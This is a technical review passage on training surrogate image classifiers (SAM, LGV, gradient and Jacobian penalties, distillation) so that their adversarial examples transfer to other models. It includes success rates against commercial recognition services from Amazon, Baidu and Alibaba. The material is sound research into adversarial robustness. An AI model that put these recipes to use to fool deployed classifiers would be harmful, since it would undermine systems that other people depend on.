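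With the neighbourhood size from the original SAM paper, $\rho=0.05$, adversarial examples from a SAM-trained surrogate fooled the ten CIFAR-10 targets 77.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best epoch of ordinary training. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, the corresponding rates were 18.7% and 14.5%.

Much larger neighbourhoods worked even better. Gubri and colleagues tuned the size on separate targets and chose a $\rho$ of 0.3 or 0.4 for SAM (the main text and appendix give different values). The table gives average success at 4/255 from ResNet-50 surrogates, and training compute relative to a full ordinary training run.

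| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cost, ImageNet | Cost, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all epochs | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.8% | 60.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4 | 8 |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2 | 2 |
| AGSAM, large neighbourhood | 53.1% | 85.7% | 2 | 2 |
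| LookSAM, large neighbourhood | 34.9% | 77.5% | 1.23 | 1.22 |

SAM beats early stopping by 28.8 percentage points on ImageNet and 15.3 on CIFAR-10. Better classification doesn't explain the gap, because the ImageNet surrogate trained with a large neighbourhood classified 74.5% of clean images correctly, against 75.7% for ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy was about equal.

Not every kind of strong regularization improves transfer. When Gubri and colleagues varied the weight decay of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates on CIFAR-10, the best value was the one they had used for the targets. For the smaller ResNet-18, a weaker decay was best. Demontis and colleagues had found that strongly regularized surrogates transferred better, but their models were much smaller, and the kind of regularization evidently matters.

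SAM and slight adversarial training have nearly equal ImageNet averages, but their success rates differ widely by target. Against the four of the ten targets that are ResNets or close relatives, SAM averaged about 76% and the slightly robust surrogate about 67%. The slightly robust surrogate did better against ViT-B (17.4% versus 4.0% for SAM) and Inception v3 (40.8% versus 20.5%). It seems that SAM makes a ResNet better at attacking similar networks and slight adversarial training helps more against less similar ones, so the average is a poor basis for choosing a surrogate to attack a transformer.

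Zhang and colleagues tested both SAM and slight adversarial training in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNette experiments. Each cell gives the SAM surrogate's success rate in per cent and, in brackets, its gain over a standard surrogate in percentage points.

| Dataset and target | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
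| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 76.1 (+21.8) | 97.5 (+17.6) | 99.8 (+7.0) | 35.0 (+16.7) | 74.7 (+35.3) | 92.3 (+36.6) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 64.3 (+22.0) | 94.1 (+22.7) | 99.7 (+9.1) | 25.2 (+12.5) | 65.7 (+33.0) | 90.9 (+37.4) |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 74.5 (+20.9) | 97.1 (+17.0) | 99.9 (+6.6) | 36.9 (+16.5) | 76.5 (+32.9) | 93.4 (+33.4) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 88.5 (+17.8) | 99.6 (+6.6) | 100.0 (+1.4) | 56.7 (+21.8) | 94.0 (+25.2) | 99.5 (+14.1) |
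| ImageNette, VGG16 | 22.8 (+11.6) | 58.7 (+30.0) | 91.4 (+29.7) | 6.1 (+4.0) | 28.1 (+17.7) | 76.0 (+42.4) |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 29.7 (+12.2) | 72.8 (+30.1) | 97.1 (+15.7) | 8.9 (+4.8) | 46.5 (+26.9) | 92.1 (+31.8) |
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | 12.8 (+5.2) | 42.3 (+24.0) | 81.0 (+31.7) | 2.3 (+1.7) | 12.6 (+8.4) | 52.4 (+32.9) |
| ImageNette, Xception | 12.8 (+4.1) | 34.7 (+16.2) | 75.3 (+31.2) | 3.3 (+1.3) | 11.6 (+5.9) | 53.7 (+34.0) |

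Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, SAM raised the attack success rate from 54.3% to 76.1%, while slight adversarial training raised it to 59.0%. SAM improved on the standard surrogate in every comparison. But on ImageNette, the slightly robust surrogate did better than SAM in untargeted attacks against MobileNetV2 and Xception at all three budgets, and against all four targets at 16/255. So in both groups' experiments, the better method depends on the target model.

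### Averaging weights and sampling them

SWA is the cheapest of the seven methods because it only averages weights that training has already produced:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

Gubri and colleagues averaged the weights from the last quarter of the training epochs. If those weights lie scattered around the edge of a basin, their average falls nearer the middle, where the loss is usually flatter. The average stays in the same basin, while SAM tends to reach a different one. Adversarial examples from the averaged model transferred slightly better than those from the early-stopped model on ImageNet, but clearly worse on CIFAR-10.

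An attacker can also keep the $K$ models separate and follow the average of their input gradients. LGV (large geometric vicinity), a method that Gubri and other colleagues published in 2022, works this way. It trains a finished model for a few more epochs at a high, constant learning rate and saves models along the way. The high rate spreads these models over a wide region of weight space.

The two kinds of averaging are closely related. For models near their average,

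$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_xL(\theta_k,x,y)\approx\nabla_xL(\bar\theta,x,y)$$

because the first-order differences cancel. One averaged model can then stand in for the whole set. The approximation gets worse as the models spread out, and spreading them out is the purpose of LGV. On ImageNet at 4/255, a single model averaged from an LGV path fooled the ten targets about 39% of the time, compared with 20.8% for SWA, and the separate LGV models together reached 53.5%. The path that the weights come from evidently matters a lot, and averaging loses some of the benefit of keeping the models apart.

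Bayesian surrogates put the same idea on a statistical footing. Many weight settings fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$ about equally well, and a Bayesian method assigns them a probability distribution $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$ instead of choosing one. The attacker draws samples from it and looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]\approx\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(\theta_k,x+\delta,y)$$

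The target model's weights are another plausible solution to the same training problem, so a perturbation that works on many such solutions is more likely to transfer to the target.

Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Bayesian sampling substantially improved transfer, and a proof that SAM solves a relaxed version of the Bayesian problem. They speculate that attacking one SAM model is therefore somewhat like attacking an ensemble. The intuition is reasonable, because if the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the SAM model is low, every model in that neighbourhood has a low loss, and the one at the centre can represent them all.

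They also used LGV to test whether SAM reaches a special region of weight space. They took a trained SAM model, trained it further on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.05, and generated adversarial examples from the models they saved along the way. Against ResNet50 at 4/255, the success rate fell from 76.8% for the single SAM model to 70.8% for the saved models together. (Another run of the single-model experiment gave 76.1%.) The error bars on the 76.8% and 70.8% figures overlap, but success fell against all four targets, at both 4/255 and 8/255, in both targeted and untargeted attacks.

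Further training with SAM raised success to 81.5%, so extra training alone was not the cause. Zhang and colleagues also started from a standard model and continued with SAM, and the set they saved reached 79.5%. The final kind of training seems to matter more than the starting point, as one would expect if transfer depends on the region where the weights end up.

The drop may be specific to CIFAR-10. Gubri and colleagues applied LGV with ordinary training to their large-neighbourhood SAM model on ImageNet, and average success at 4/255 rose from 48.8% to 54.7%. The benefit of attacking many models may have outweighed the harm from leaving the flat region. But LGV from an ordinary model reached 53.5%, so starting from SAM added only 1.2 percentage points.

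### Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy gap

The saved states of a single training run, called checkpoints, can also form an ensemble. In Li, He and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, the attacker selects them by a measure of overfitting, the difference between training accuracy and validation accuracy:

$$G_t=A_t^{\mathrm{train}}-A_t^{\mathrm{val}},\qquad p_t=\frac{e^{-kG_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-kG_j}}$$

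A smaller gap $G_t$ gives checkpoint $t$ a larger weight $p_t$. With $k=1$ and the gap in percentage points, a checkpoint with a gap of 2 points has about 150 times the weight of one with a gap of 7. The attacker discards checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value, then takes the highest-weighted ones until their weights add up to 98%. The attacker uses the weights only to choose checkpoints, and the attack averages their gradients equally.

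Using a ResNet-18 surrogate on ImageNet at 16/255, Li and colleagues fooled four convolutional targets 89.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for LGV and 52.4% for a conventional ensemble of four architectures. Against four transformers, the ensemble did better, as expected, with 37.6% to their 33.3%, since two of its four members were transformers. Picking checkpoints evenly at random, ignoring the gap, gave 80.8% on the convolutional targets, so most of the method's success comes from using many checkpoints, and the selection rule adds about 8 points.

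The attacker can compute the gap without access to the target. But Li and colleagues didn't compare their ensemble with a SAM model or a single early checkpoint, so we don't know whether it transfers better than those simpler choices. The rule also seems to conflict with Gubri and colleagues' finding that a single checkpoint from before the first drop in the learning rate transfers worse than one from just after it. The gap usually grows during training, so the rule probably favors checkpoints from before the drop. Averaging may resolve the conflict. These high-rate checkpoints are much like the models that LGV collects, and their individual peculiarities could cancel when the attacker combines their gradients.

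### How flat weights could improve an attack on images

PGD changes the image, not the weights, so flat weights can help only by changing the function that the network computes. But networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. The adversarial examples therefore stay the same, although the sharpness can change greatly. It is more useful to study how SAM changes the input gradients than how much it flattens the minimum.

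It might make them smoother. In the first layer, with weight matrix $W$, a change $\delta$ to the image has the same effect as a change $E$ to the weights:

$$W(x+\delta)=(W+E)\,x,\qquad E=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

A network that tolerates small changes to these weights should therefore tolerate some small changes to images. But the link is weak, because the matrix $E$ is different for every image, whereas SAM trains the network to tolerate one shift of the weights at a time for a whole batch of images. This may be why SAM smoothed the input loss only slightly and unreliably in Zhang and colleagues' measurements.

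Gubri and colleagues combined SAM with attacks including variance tuning, which smooths the surrogate's gradient over nearby images, and reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which searches for an adversarial example in a flat region of the input loss. If SAM worked mainly by smoothing the input loss, these two attacks should close much of the gap between the surrogates, but on ImageNet at 4/255 they did not.

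| Attack | Ordinary surrogate | SAM surrogate, large neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Variance tuning | 24.9% | 59.4% |
| RAP | 26.2% | 56.2% |

Each attack gains about as much on the SAM surrogate as on the ordinary one, or more, and the SAM surrogate stays at least 30 points ahead. Another way of smoothing the gradient might close more of the gap, but these results make it unlikely that input smoothness is the gap's main cause.

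The evidence for gradient similarity is stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, SAM raised the average cosine between the gradients of a ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target from 0.141 to 0.196, while slight adversarial training left it almost unchanged. Under the small-step approximation, SAM's increase means that a perturbation of the same length would raise the target's loss about 39% more. This could explain why SAM does so well on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, where similarity matters most.

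A rough model shows what such a rise could mean. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all networks share and a private part, with the private parts perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. If $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the lengths of the private parts relative to the shared one, then

$$\cos(g_s,g_t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r_s^2}\,\sqrt{1+r_t^2}}$$

If the standard surrogate and the target have equal private shares, a cosine of 0.141 means that $r^2$ is about 6.1 for both. For the cosine with the same target to reach 0.196, the surrogate's $r_s^2$ must fall to about 2.7. Under this model, SAM removes more than half of the squared length of the private part, as averaging over many models would also tend to do. The model is crude, and the cosines are averages over images, but it connects SAM to LGV and Bayesian sampling without assuming that the loss is smoother in the input.

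It is less clear which factor explains the benefit of early stopping. Miller and Vosoughi attribute it to both lower curvature and more universal gradients. Gubri and colleagues reported sharpness only in the weights, and only for a surrogate with ordinary training, not for the SAM surrogates, which transferred better. They released the SAM models publicly, so anyone could measure the models' input curvature and gradient similarity to the ten targets without training a new surrogate.

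## Penalties on input gradients

With a small training budget $b$, adversarial training adds roughly $b\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ to the loss on each image. A developer can add such a term directly, without searching for adversarial examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used penalties of this kind as a defence. Their penalized models were more accurate than ordinary ones on examples made to fool other models. Examples made to fool the penalized models also fooled people, which suggests that these models could help an attacker who wants perturbations that work widely.

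### Three penalties and how to compute them

Zhang and colleagues tested two penalties in the input space and one in the weight space. Let $z(x)$ be the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Let $J$ be their Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class that holds the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the image. The three training objectives are

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2 \quad\text{(input gradient)}$$

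$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|J(x)\|_F \quad\text{(input Jacobian)}$$

$$L(\theta)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2^2 \quad\text{(weight gradient)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. The first two objectives are averages over the training images.

Computing the first penalty takes double backpropagation:

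1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the image to get $\nabla_x L$, and keep a record of that calculation.
3. Add the length of $\nabla_x L$ to the loss.
4. Backpropagate the total through the whole record to the weights.

This does not build a full Hessian. The weight penalty works the same way, except that the gradient in step 2 is with respect to the weights. Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class. Backpropagating a random combination of the logits takes less compute and gives an estimate of $\|J\|_F^2$, because the squared length of the resulting gradient is proportional to it on average.

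The weight penalty is a close relative of SAM. For a small neighbourhood $\rho$, the worst-case loss that SAM minimizes is about $L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2$.

### From shorter gradients to lower curvature

None of the three penalties contains the curvature $\lambda_{\max}(H)$. For the input-gradient penalty, with $g=\nabla_x L$, Zhang and colleagues argue that

$$\lambda_{\max}(H)\;\le\;\|H\|_F\;\approx\;\|g\,g^{\top}\|_F\;=\;\|g\|_2^2$$

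The middle step approximates the Hessian with a product of first derivatives. This is reasonable on average if the logits are locally linear and one samples the labels from the model's predicted probabilities, but it can fail badly with the true label. In a two-class logistic classifier that gives the true label probability $p$, the curvature is $p/(1-p)$ times $\|g\|_2^2$. At $p=0.99$, it is 99 times the supposed upper limit.

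Shortening the gradient may also not help the attacker, because PGD depends on the ratio of curvature to gradient length. Here that ratio is $p\,\|w\|_2$, where $w$ are the classifier's weights. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty by raising $p$, which leaves the ratio almost unchanged. Only smaller weights lower the ratio and so make the loss smoother for PGD.

The Jacobian penalty closes this loophole, because $J$ doesn't depend on the label or on $p$. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear in the image within small regions. Inside each region,

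$$H=J^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-p\,p^{\top}\right)J,\qquad \lambda_{\max}(H)\le\tfrac{1}{2}\|J\|_F^2$$

where $p$ is now the vector of class probabilities. This bound needs no approximation, but it leaves out the boundaries between regions, where the gradient jumps. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker link, that the loss gradient vanishes as the Jacobian does.

For the weight penalty, they cite a 2022 proof by Dherin and colleagues that pressure to keep weight gradients small also keeps input gradients small, though this effect was weak in the models they trained.

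### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette

The tables give untargeted PGD success rates as percentages, averaged over three random seeds, and clean test accuracy for one seed. The surrogates are ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNette.

| CIFAR-10 surrogate | Clean accuracy | ResNet50, 4/255 | VGG16, 4/255 | InceptionV3, 4/255 | DenseNet121, 4/255 | ResNet50, 8/255 | VGG16, 8/255 | InceptionV3, 8/255 | DenseNet121, 8/255 |
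|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 54.3 | 42.3 | 53.6 | 70.7 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.1 | 93.0 |
| Input gradient | 92.8 | 62.3 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Jacobian | 94.5 | 74.2 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| Weight gradient | 92.8 | 64.9 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 94.2 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 92.8 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 76.1 | 64.3 | 74.5 | 88.5 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 99.6 |
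| SAM + input gradient | 92.7 | 64.7 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 65.4 | 97.6 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| SAM + Jacobian | 95.2 | 83.1 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 91.5 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.9 |

| ImageNette surrogate | Clean accuracy | VGG16, 4/255 | DenseNet121, 4/255 | MobileNetV2, 4/255 | Xception, 4/255 | VGG16, 8/255 | DenseNet121, 8/255 | MobileNetV2, 8/255 | Xception, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
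| Standard | 96.7 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 28.7 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| Input gradient | 96.1 | 21.0 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 62.5 | 85.6 | 65.2 | 58.4 |
| Jacobian | 96.3 | 26.3 | 37.3 | 21.7 | 20.5 | 68.5 | 87.0 | 67.6 | 56.0 |
| Weight gradient | 97.1 | 13.2 | 20.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 33.3 | 51.1 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| SAM | 97.5 | 22.8 | 29.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 58.7 | 72.8 | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| SAM + input gradient | 96.5 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 72.5 | 92.6 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
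| SAM + Jacobian | 96.8 | 32.7 | 46.3 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 73.1 | 65.9 |

On ImageNette with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack success rate against DenseNet121 rises from 42.7% with the standard surrogate to 85.6% with the input-gradient penalty and 87.0% with the Jacobian penalty. The input-gradient results depend heavily on the random seed, with error bars of up to 16 points at this budget, compared with less than 6 for the Jacobian penalty.

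The surrogate with the smoothest input loss doesn't always produce the most transferable examples. SAM smooths the input loss far less than the input-gradient or Jacobian penalty does. Yet on CIFAR-10 it matches or beats the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons and all 12 targeted ones. It beats the Jacobian penalty in 11 of the untargeted comparisons but only 7 of the targeted ones. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, examples from the input-gradient surrogate transfer worse to DenseNet121 than those from the standard surrogate (63.7% versus 70.7%).

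Gradient similarity accounts for much of this. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty raised the average gradient cosine similarity with a standard VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.185, close to SAM's 0.196, while the input-gradient penalty left it almost unchanged. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) also provides some direct evidence, reporting that training models to have dissimilar Jacobians significantly reduced transfer between them.

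On ImageNette the order reverses. SAM does worse than the Jacobian penalty in all 24 comparisons and worse than the input-gradient penalty in nearly all. This may be partly due to weak settings rather than the methods themselves. Zhang and colleagues tried five strengths of each penalty, and the ImageNette results for SAM and the weight penalty come from the weakest. Gubri and colleagues found that SAM transferred much better with a larger neighbourhood. Pretraining may also contribute, since only the ImageNette surrogates were pretrained.

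### Combining the penalties with SAM

Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with both input penalties and SAM, because the penalties are best at smoothing and SAM is best at aligning gradients. The combined training uses SAM to find weights where the penalized loss stays low throughout a neighbourhood.

Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty improved transfer more than either did alone. Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the combination reached a success rate of 83.1%, compared with 76.1% for SAM alone, 74.2% for the Jacobian penalty alone and 54.3% for the standard surrogate. Adding momentum to the attack on a standard surrogate raised success only to 58.4%. In targeted attacks on the same model at 8/255, the combination raised success from 39.4% to 85.5%.

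SAM with the input-gradient penalty helps much less at small budgets on CIFAR-10. At 4/255 it reached 64.7% against ResNet50, more than 11 points below SAM alone, and it did worse than a standard surrogate against DenseNet121. This may be because adding the input-gradient penalty lowered SAM's cosine with VGG16 from 0.196 to 0.153, whereas adding the Jacobian penalty raised it to 0.219. At 8/255 the extra smoothness makes up for most of the loss, and the results for SAM with each penalty are within about 2.5 points of each other.

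The weakness didn't appear on ImageNette, where SAM with the input-gradient penalty beat SAM alone against all four targets at 4/255. SAM with the penalty was also the better combination when Zhang and colleagues sent their ImageNette examples to image-recognition services run by Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Untargeted success rates at 16/255 were as follows:

| Surrogate | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
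|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Input gradient | 23.6% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Jacobian | 22.6% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| SAM | 16.4% | 59.2% | 68.2% |
| SAM + input gradient | 28.4% | 63.8% | 93.4% |
| SAM + Jacobian | 16.2% | 61.2% | 79.0% |

So the Jacobian combination is the safer choice at 4/255, but an attacker with a large budget may do better with the input-gradient one.

### Training cost

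By a rough count of passes, double backpropagation and SAM each about double the compute per training step, so SAM with the input-gradient penalty takes about four times as much compute as ordinary training. An exact Jacobian takes more because both datasets have ten classes. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' adversarial training used ten attack steps per update for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and five attack steps per update for 50 epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNette.

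The penalties have little effect on clean accuracy. The input-gradient penalty lowered it by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNette. The Jacobian penalty left it about the same on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.5 points on ImageNette.

### Fine-tuning an ImageNet model

Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, applied such penalties to the full ImageNet dataset without training from scratch. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it for ten epochs with one or both of these terms added to the loss:

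$$R_1=\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2,\qquad R_2=\left\|\frac{\nabla_xL(x+hd)-\nabla_xL(x)}{h}\right\|_2^2$$

The direction $d$ follows the signs of the input gradient, and each penalty has its own step $h$. The slope penalty $R_1$ needs only the loss at two points, so it avoids double backpropagation. Because $d$ uses the gradient's signs, $R_1$ measures the sum of the gradient's absolute components instead of its Euclidean length, which suits a per-pixel attack budget. The curvature penalty $R_2$ measures how much the gradient changes over a finite distance, so it also includes the gradient's jumps between linear regions, which the Hessian does not capture.

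Wu and colleagues used PGD on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 to attack ten convolutional targets, on 5,000 images that all the targets classified correctly. They also fine-tuned a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and used it to attack five targets, counting all test images. The table gives average success rates.

| Surrogate | ImageNet, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7% | 38.8% | 64.9% |
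| Slope penalty | 64.5% | 58.9% | 91.6% |
| Curvature penalty | 67.6% | 64.2% | 93.7% |
| Both | 69.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% |

Fine-tuning the surrogate with both penalties raises average success on ImageNet from 27.7% to 69.9%. ILA++, the best of the specialized attacks tested on the original ResNet-50, reached 62.9%, so changing the surrogate again helped more than changing the attack. However, none of the targets was a transformer, and SAM's large gains on ImageNet mostly disappeared against ViT-B.

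The curvature penalty's lead over the slope penalty is weak evidence that curvature matters more. Both had the same nominal weight, but they measure different quantities, so one may have acted more strongly. The results from using both at once have the same problem.

Wu and colleagues also compared losses on CIFAR-10, using PGD examples made on the penalized DenseNet and on the original DenseNet. The examples from the penalized DenseNet had a much lower loss than the others when each set was tested on its own surrogate, but a higher loss when both were tested on a ResNet18 target. The attack still fooled the penalized surrogate on nearly every image. One would expect these results if the penalty removes peaks in the loss that only the surrogate has.

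### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization limits the Jacobian indirectly, through the weights. It divides each layer's weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, the most that $W$ can stretch any vector:

$$\widetilde W=\frac{W}{\|W\|_2}$$

Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Networks under Spectrum Control*, describe how developers of image generators find this norm by power iteration. They multiply a random vector by $W$ and its transpose in turn, rescaling each time, until it settles on the direction that $W$ stretches most. In a ReLU network with $m$ layers,

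$$\|J(x)\|_2\le\prod_{l=1}^{m}\|W_l\|_2$$

so capping every factor at 1 also caps the Jacobian. The bound is loose. If one layer multiplies two inputs by 1 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, each layer has a norm of 1, but together they shrink everything tenfold.

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) used spectral normalization for defence, which raised the test accuracy of adversarially trained AlexNet models by 4 to 11 percentage points. Wang and Farnia, in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to surrogates. They proved bounds on how much transfer rates can differ between training images and new ones, which suggest that limiting spectral norms should help. In their experiments, transfer was also better with this type of regularization. They attribute the benefit to generalization, meaning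 that the surrogate behaves similarly on images it has and hasn't seen.

Zhang and colleagues dispute that explanation and attribute the benefit to smoothness, since smaller spectral norms limit the input gradients. Their results with CIFAR-10 surrogates support this view. The input-gradient penalty widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 5.6 to 7.2 points, yet improved untargeted transfer in 11 of 12 comparisons.

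## Data augmentation, label smoothing and distillation

Developers use data augmentation to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but it tends to make transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with three kinds of augmentation and with label smoothing, which alters only the labels:

- Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion.
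- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels according to area.
- Cutout blanks out a random part of the image and keeps the label.
- Label smoothing keeps the image but moves some of the label's probability from the true class to all the other classes equally.

They tried five strengths of each. For Mixup and CutMix, these ranged from mixing about 10% of the training images to mixing 90%. The table gives PGD success rates at 8/255, in per cent, against a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet121 on ImageNette.

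| Surrogate training | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNette, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 79.9 | 39.4 | 42.7 |
| Mild Mixup | 95.0 | 57.1 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| Strong Mixup | 96.1 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| Mild CutMix | 95.5 | 46.4 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Strong CutMix | 95.9 | 19.5 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Mild Cutout | 95.1 | 78.7 | 35.8 | 40.5 |
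| Strong Cutout | 95.8 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 34.5 |
| Mild label smoothing | 94.8 | 47.5 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Strong label smoothing | 94.4 | 50.7 | 13.5 | 10.2 |

Mild CutMix lowers untargeted success on CIFAR-10 from 79.9% to 46.4%, even though it makes the surrogate about one point more accurate. Strong CutMix lowers it to 19.5%. Mild Cutout lowers it only slightly, within the variation between random seeds.

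### Gradients that turn away from ordinary models

Zhang and colleagues explain both these losses and the harm from large training budgets by saying that training on altered data turns the surrogate's gradients away from those of ordinary models.

Their measurements support this. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target was 0.141 for standard training, 0.103 for Cutout, 0.047 for label smoothing, 0.036 for CutMix and 0.035 for Mixup. The three methods that change the labels reduced the similarity most. Label smoothing also made the surrogates smoother, but evidently not enough to make up for this loss.

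If the problem comes entirely from a mismatch in training data, it should disappear when the surrogate and target are trained with the same augmentation. The next table compares a standard surrogate with a matched one against VGG16 targets trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists the standard surrogate's result first.

| Training of the target | Gradient cosine | Untargeted success, % | Targeted success, % |
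|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.135 → 0.140 | 76.3 → 79.1 | 38.8 → 32.9 |
| CutMix | 0.056 → 0.064 | 79.5 → 54.6 | 42.4 → 14.2 |
| Mixup | 0.038 → 0.160 | 69.3 → 54.4 | 37.5 → 15.8 |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 → 0.022 | 72.3 → 46.7 | 34.6 → 11.9 |

Matching the surrogate to the target improves gradient alignment every time but makes transfer worse in every comparison except untargeted Cutout. The Mixup result is the hardest to explain, because the matched surrogate's gradients agree with the target's about four times as well, but its adversarial examples succeed 15 percentage points less often. Gradient similarity on the original image can't explain this drop. A less smooth loss might, since Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, but label-smoothed surrogates are smoother than standard ones and their success rate drops even more.

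An attacker therefore gains little by copying whichever of these augmentations the target's developer used. A surrogate trained with SAM and a Jacobian penalty, but none of the four methods, fooled all four targets on more than 94% of images. Matching does help against adversarially trained targets, where it raised untargeted success from 22.5% to 69.6% for a training budget of 0.05.

### Soft labels from a teacher

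Label smoothing spreads probability over the wrong classes regardless of the image. In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) supplies the probabilities, and a new model (the student) learns to reproduce them. A teacher might give a photo of a papillon, a small dog, some probability of being a chihuahua and almost none of being a goldfish. Researchers call this information about the wrong classes dark knowledge.

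Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, used such students as surrogates. (This is a different group from the one that proved the lower bound on transfer.) They applied CutMix to each training image to get a mixed image $\tilde x$, discarded the usual CutMix label, and trained the student's probabilities $q_j$ to match the teacher's probabilities $t_j$:

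$$\min_{\theta}\;-\sum_{j}t_j(\tilde x)\,\log q_j(\tilde x)$$

On CIFAR-10, soft labels barely improved transfer without CutMix. With FGSM at 16/255, adversarial examples from a standard ResNet18 fooled DenseNet121 on 73.0% of images, compared with 74.1% for a student trained on unmixed images and 90.7% for a student trained on CutMix images. The teacher gave nearly all the probability to one class on most of the unmixed training images, so its soft labels were nearly the same as ordinary labels.

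Their ImageNet experiments separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. They attacked nine targets, three standard and six with defences, using ResNet18 surrogates and a strong combination of transfer attacks at 16/255. Attacks from a standard surrogate succeeded 60.4% of the time on average. Training the surrogate on CutMix images with their usual labels lowered this to 52.0%, while using CutMix with the teacher's labels raised it to 78.3%. Mixup and Cutout with their usual labels also made transfer slightly or moderately worse.

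The two CutMix surrogates learned from the same kind of altered images, and only the labels differed. Altered images evidently don't harm transfer if the labels suit them, at least with CutMix, which weakens the general claim that a shift in the training data harms transfer. Yang and colleagues didn't measure gradient similarity, so their results don't show whether the student's gradients are more similar to the targets'.

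Adversarial examples transferred best when the student was trained only on the teacher's probabilities, with none of the ordinary label mixed in. The choice of teacher also matters. A DenseNet121 student averaged 79.6% over the nine targets with a DenseNet121 teacher and 90.2% with a ResNet18 teacher. But a ResNet18 student also did better with a ResNet18 teacher than with a DenseNet121 one, which suggests that the gain doesn't come from combining two architectures, as it might when attacking an ensemble. Yang and colleagues leave open which teacher is best.

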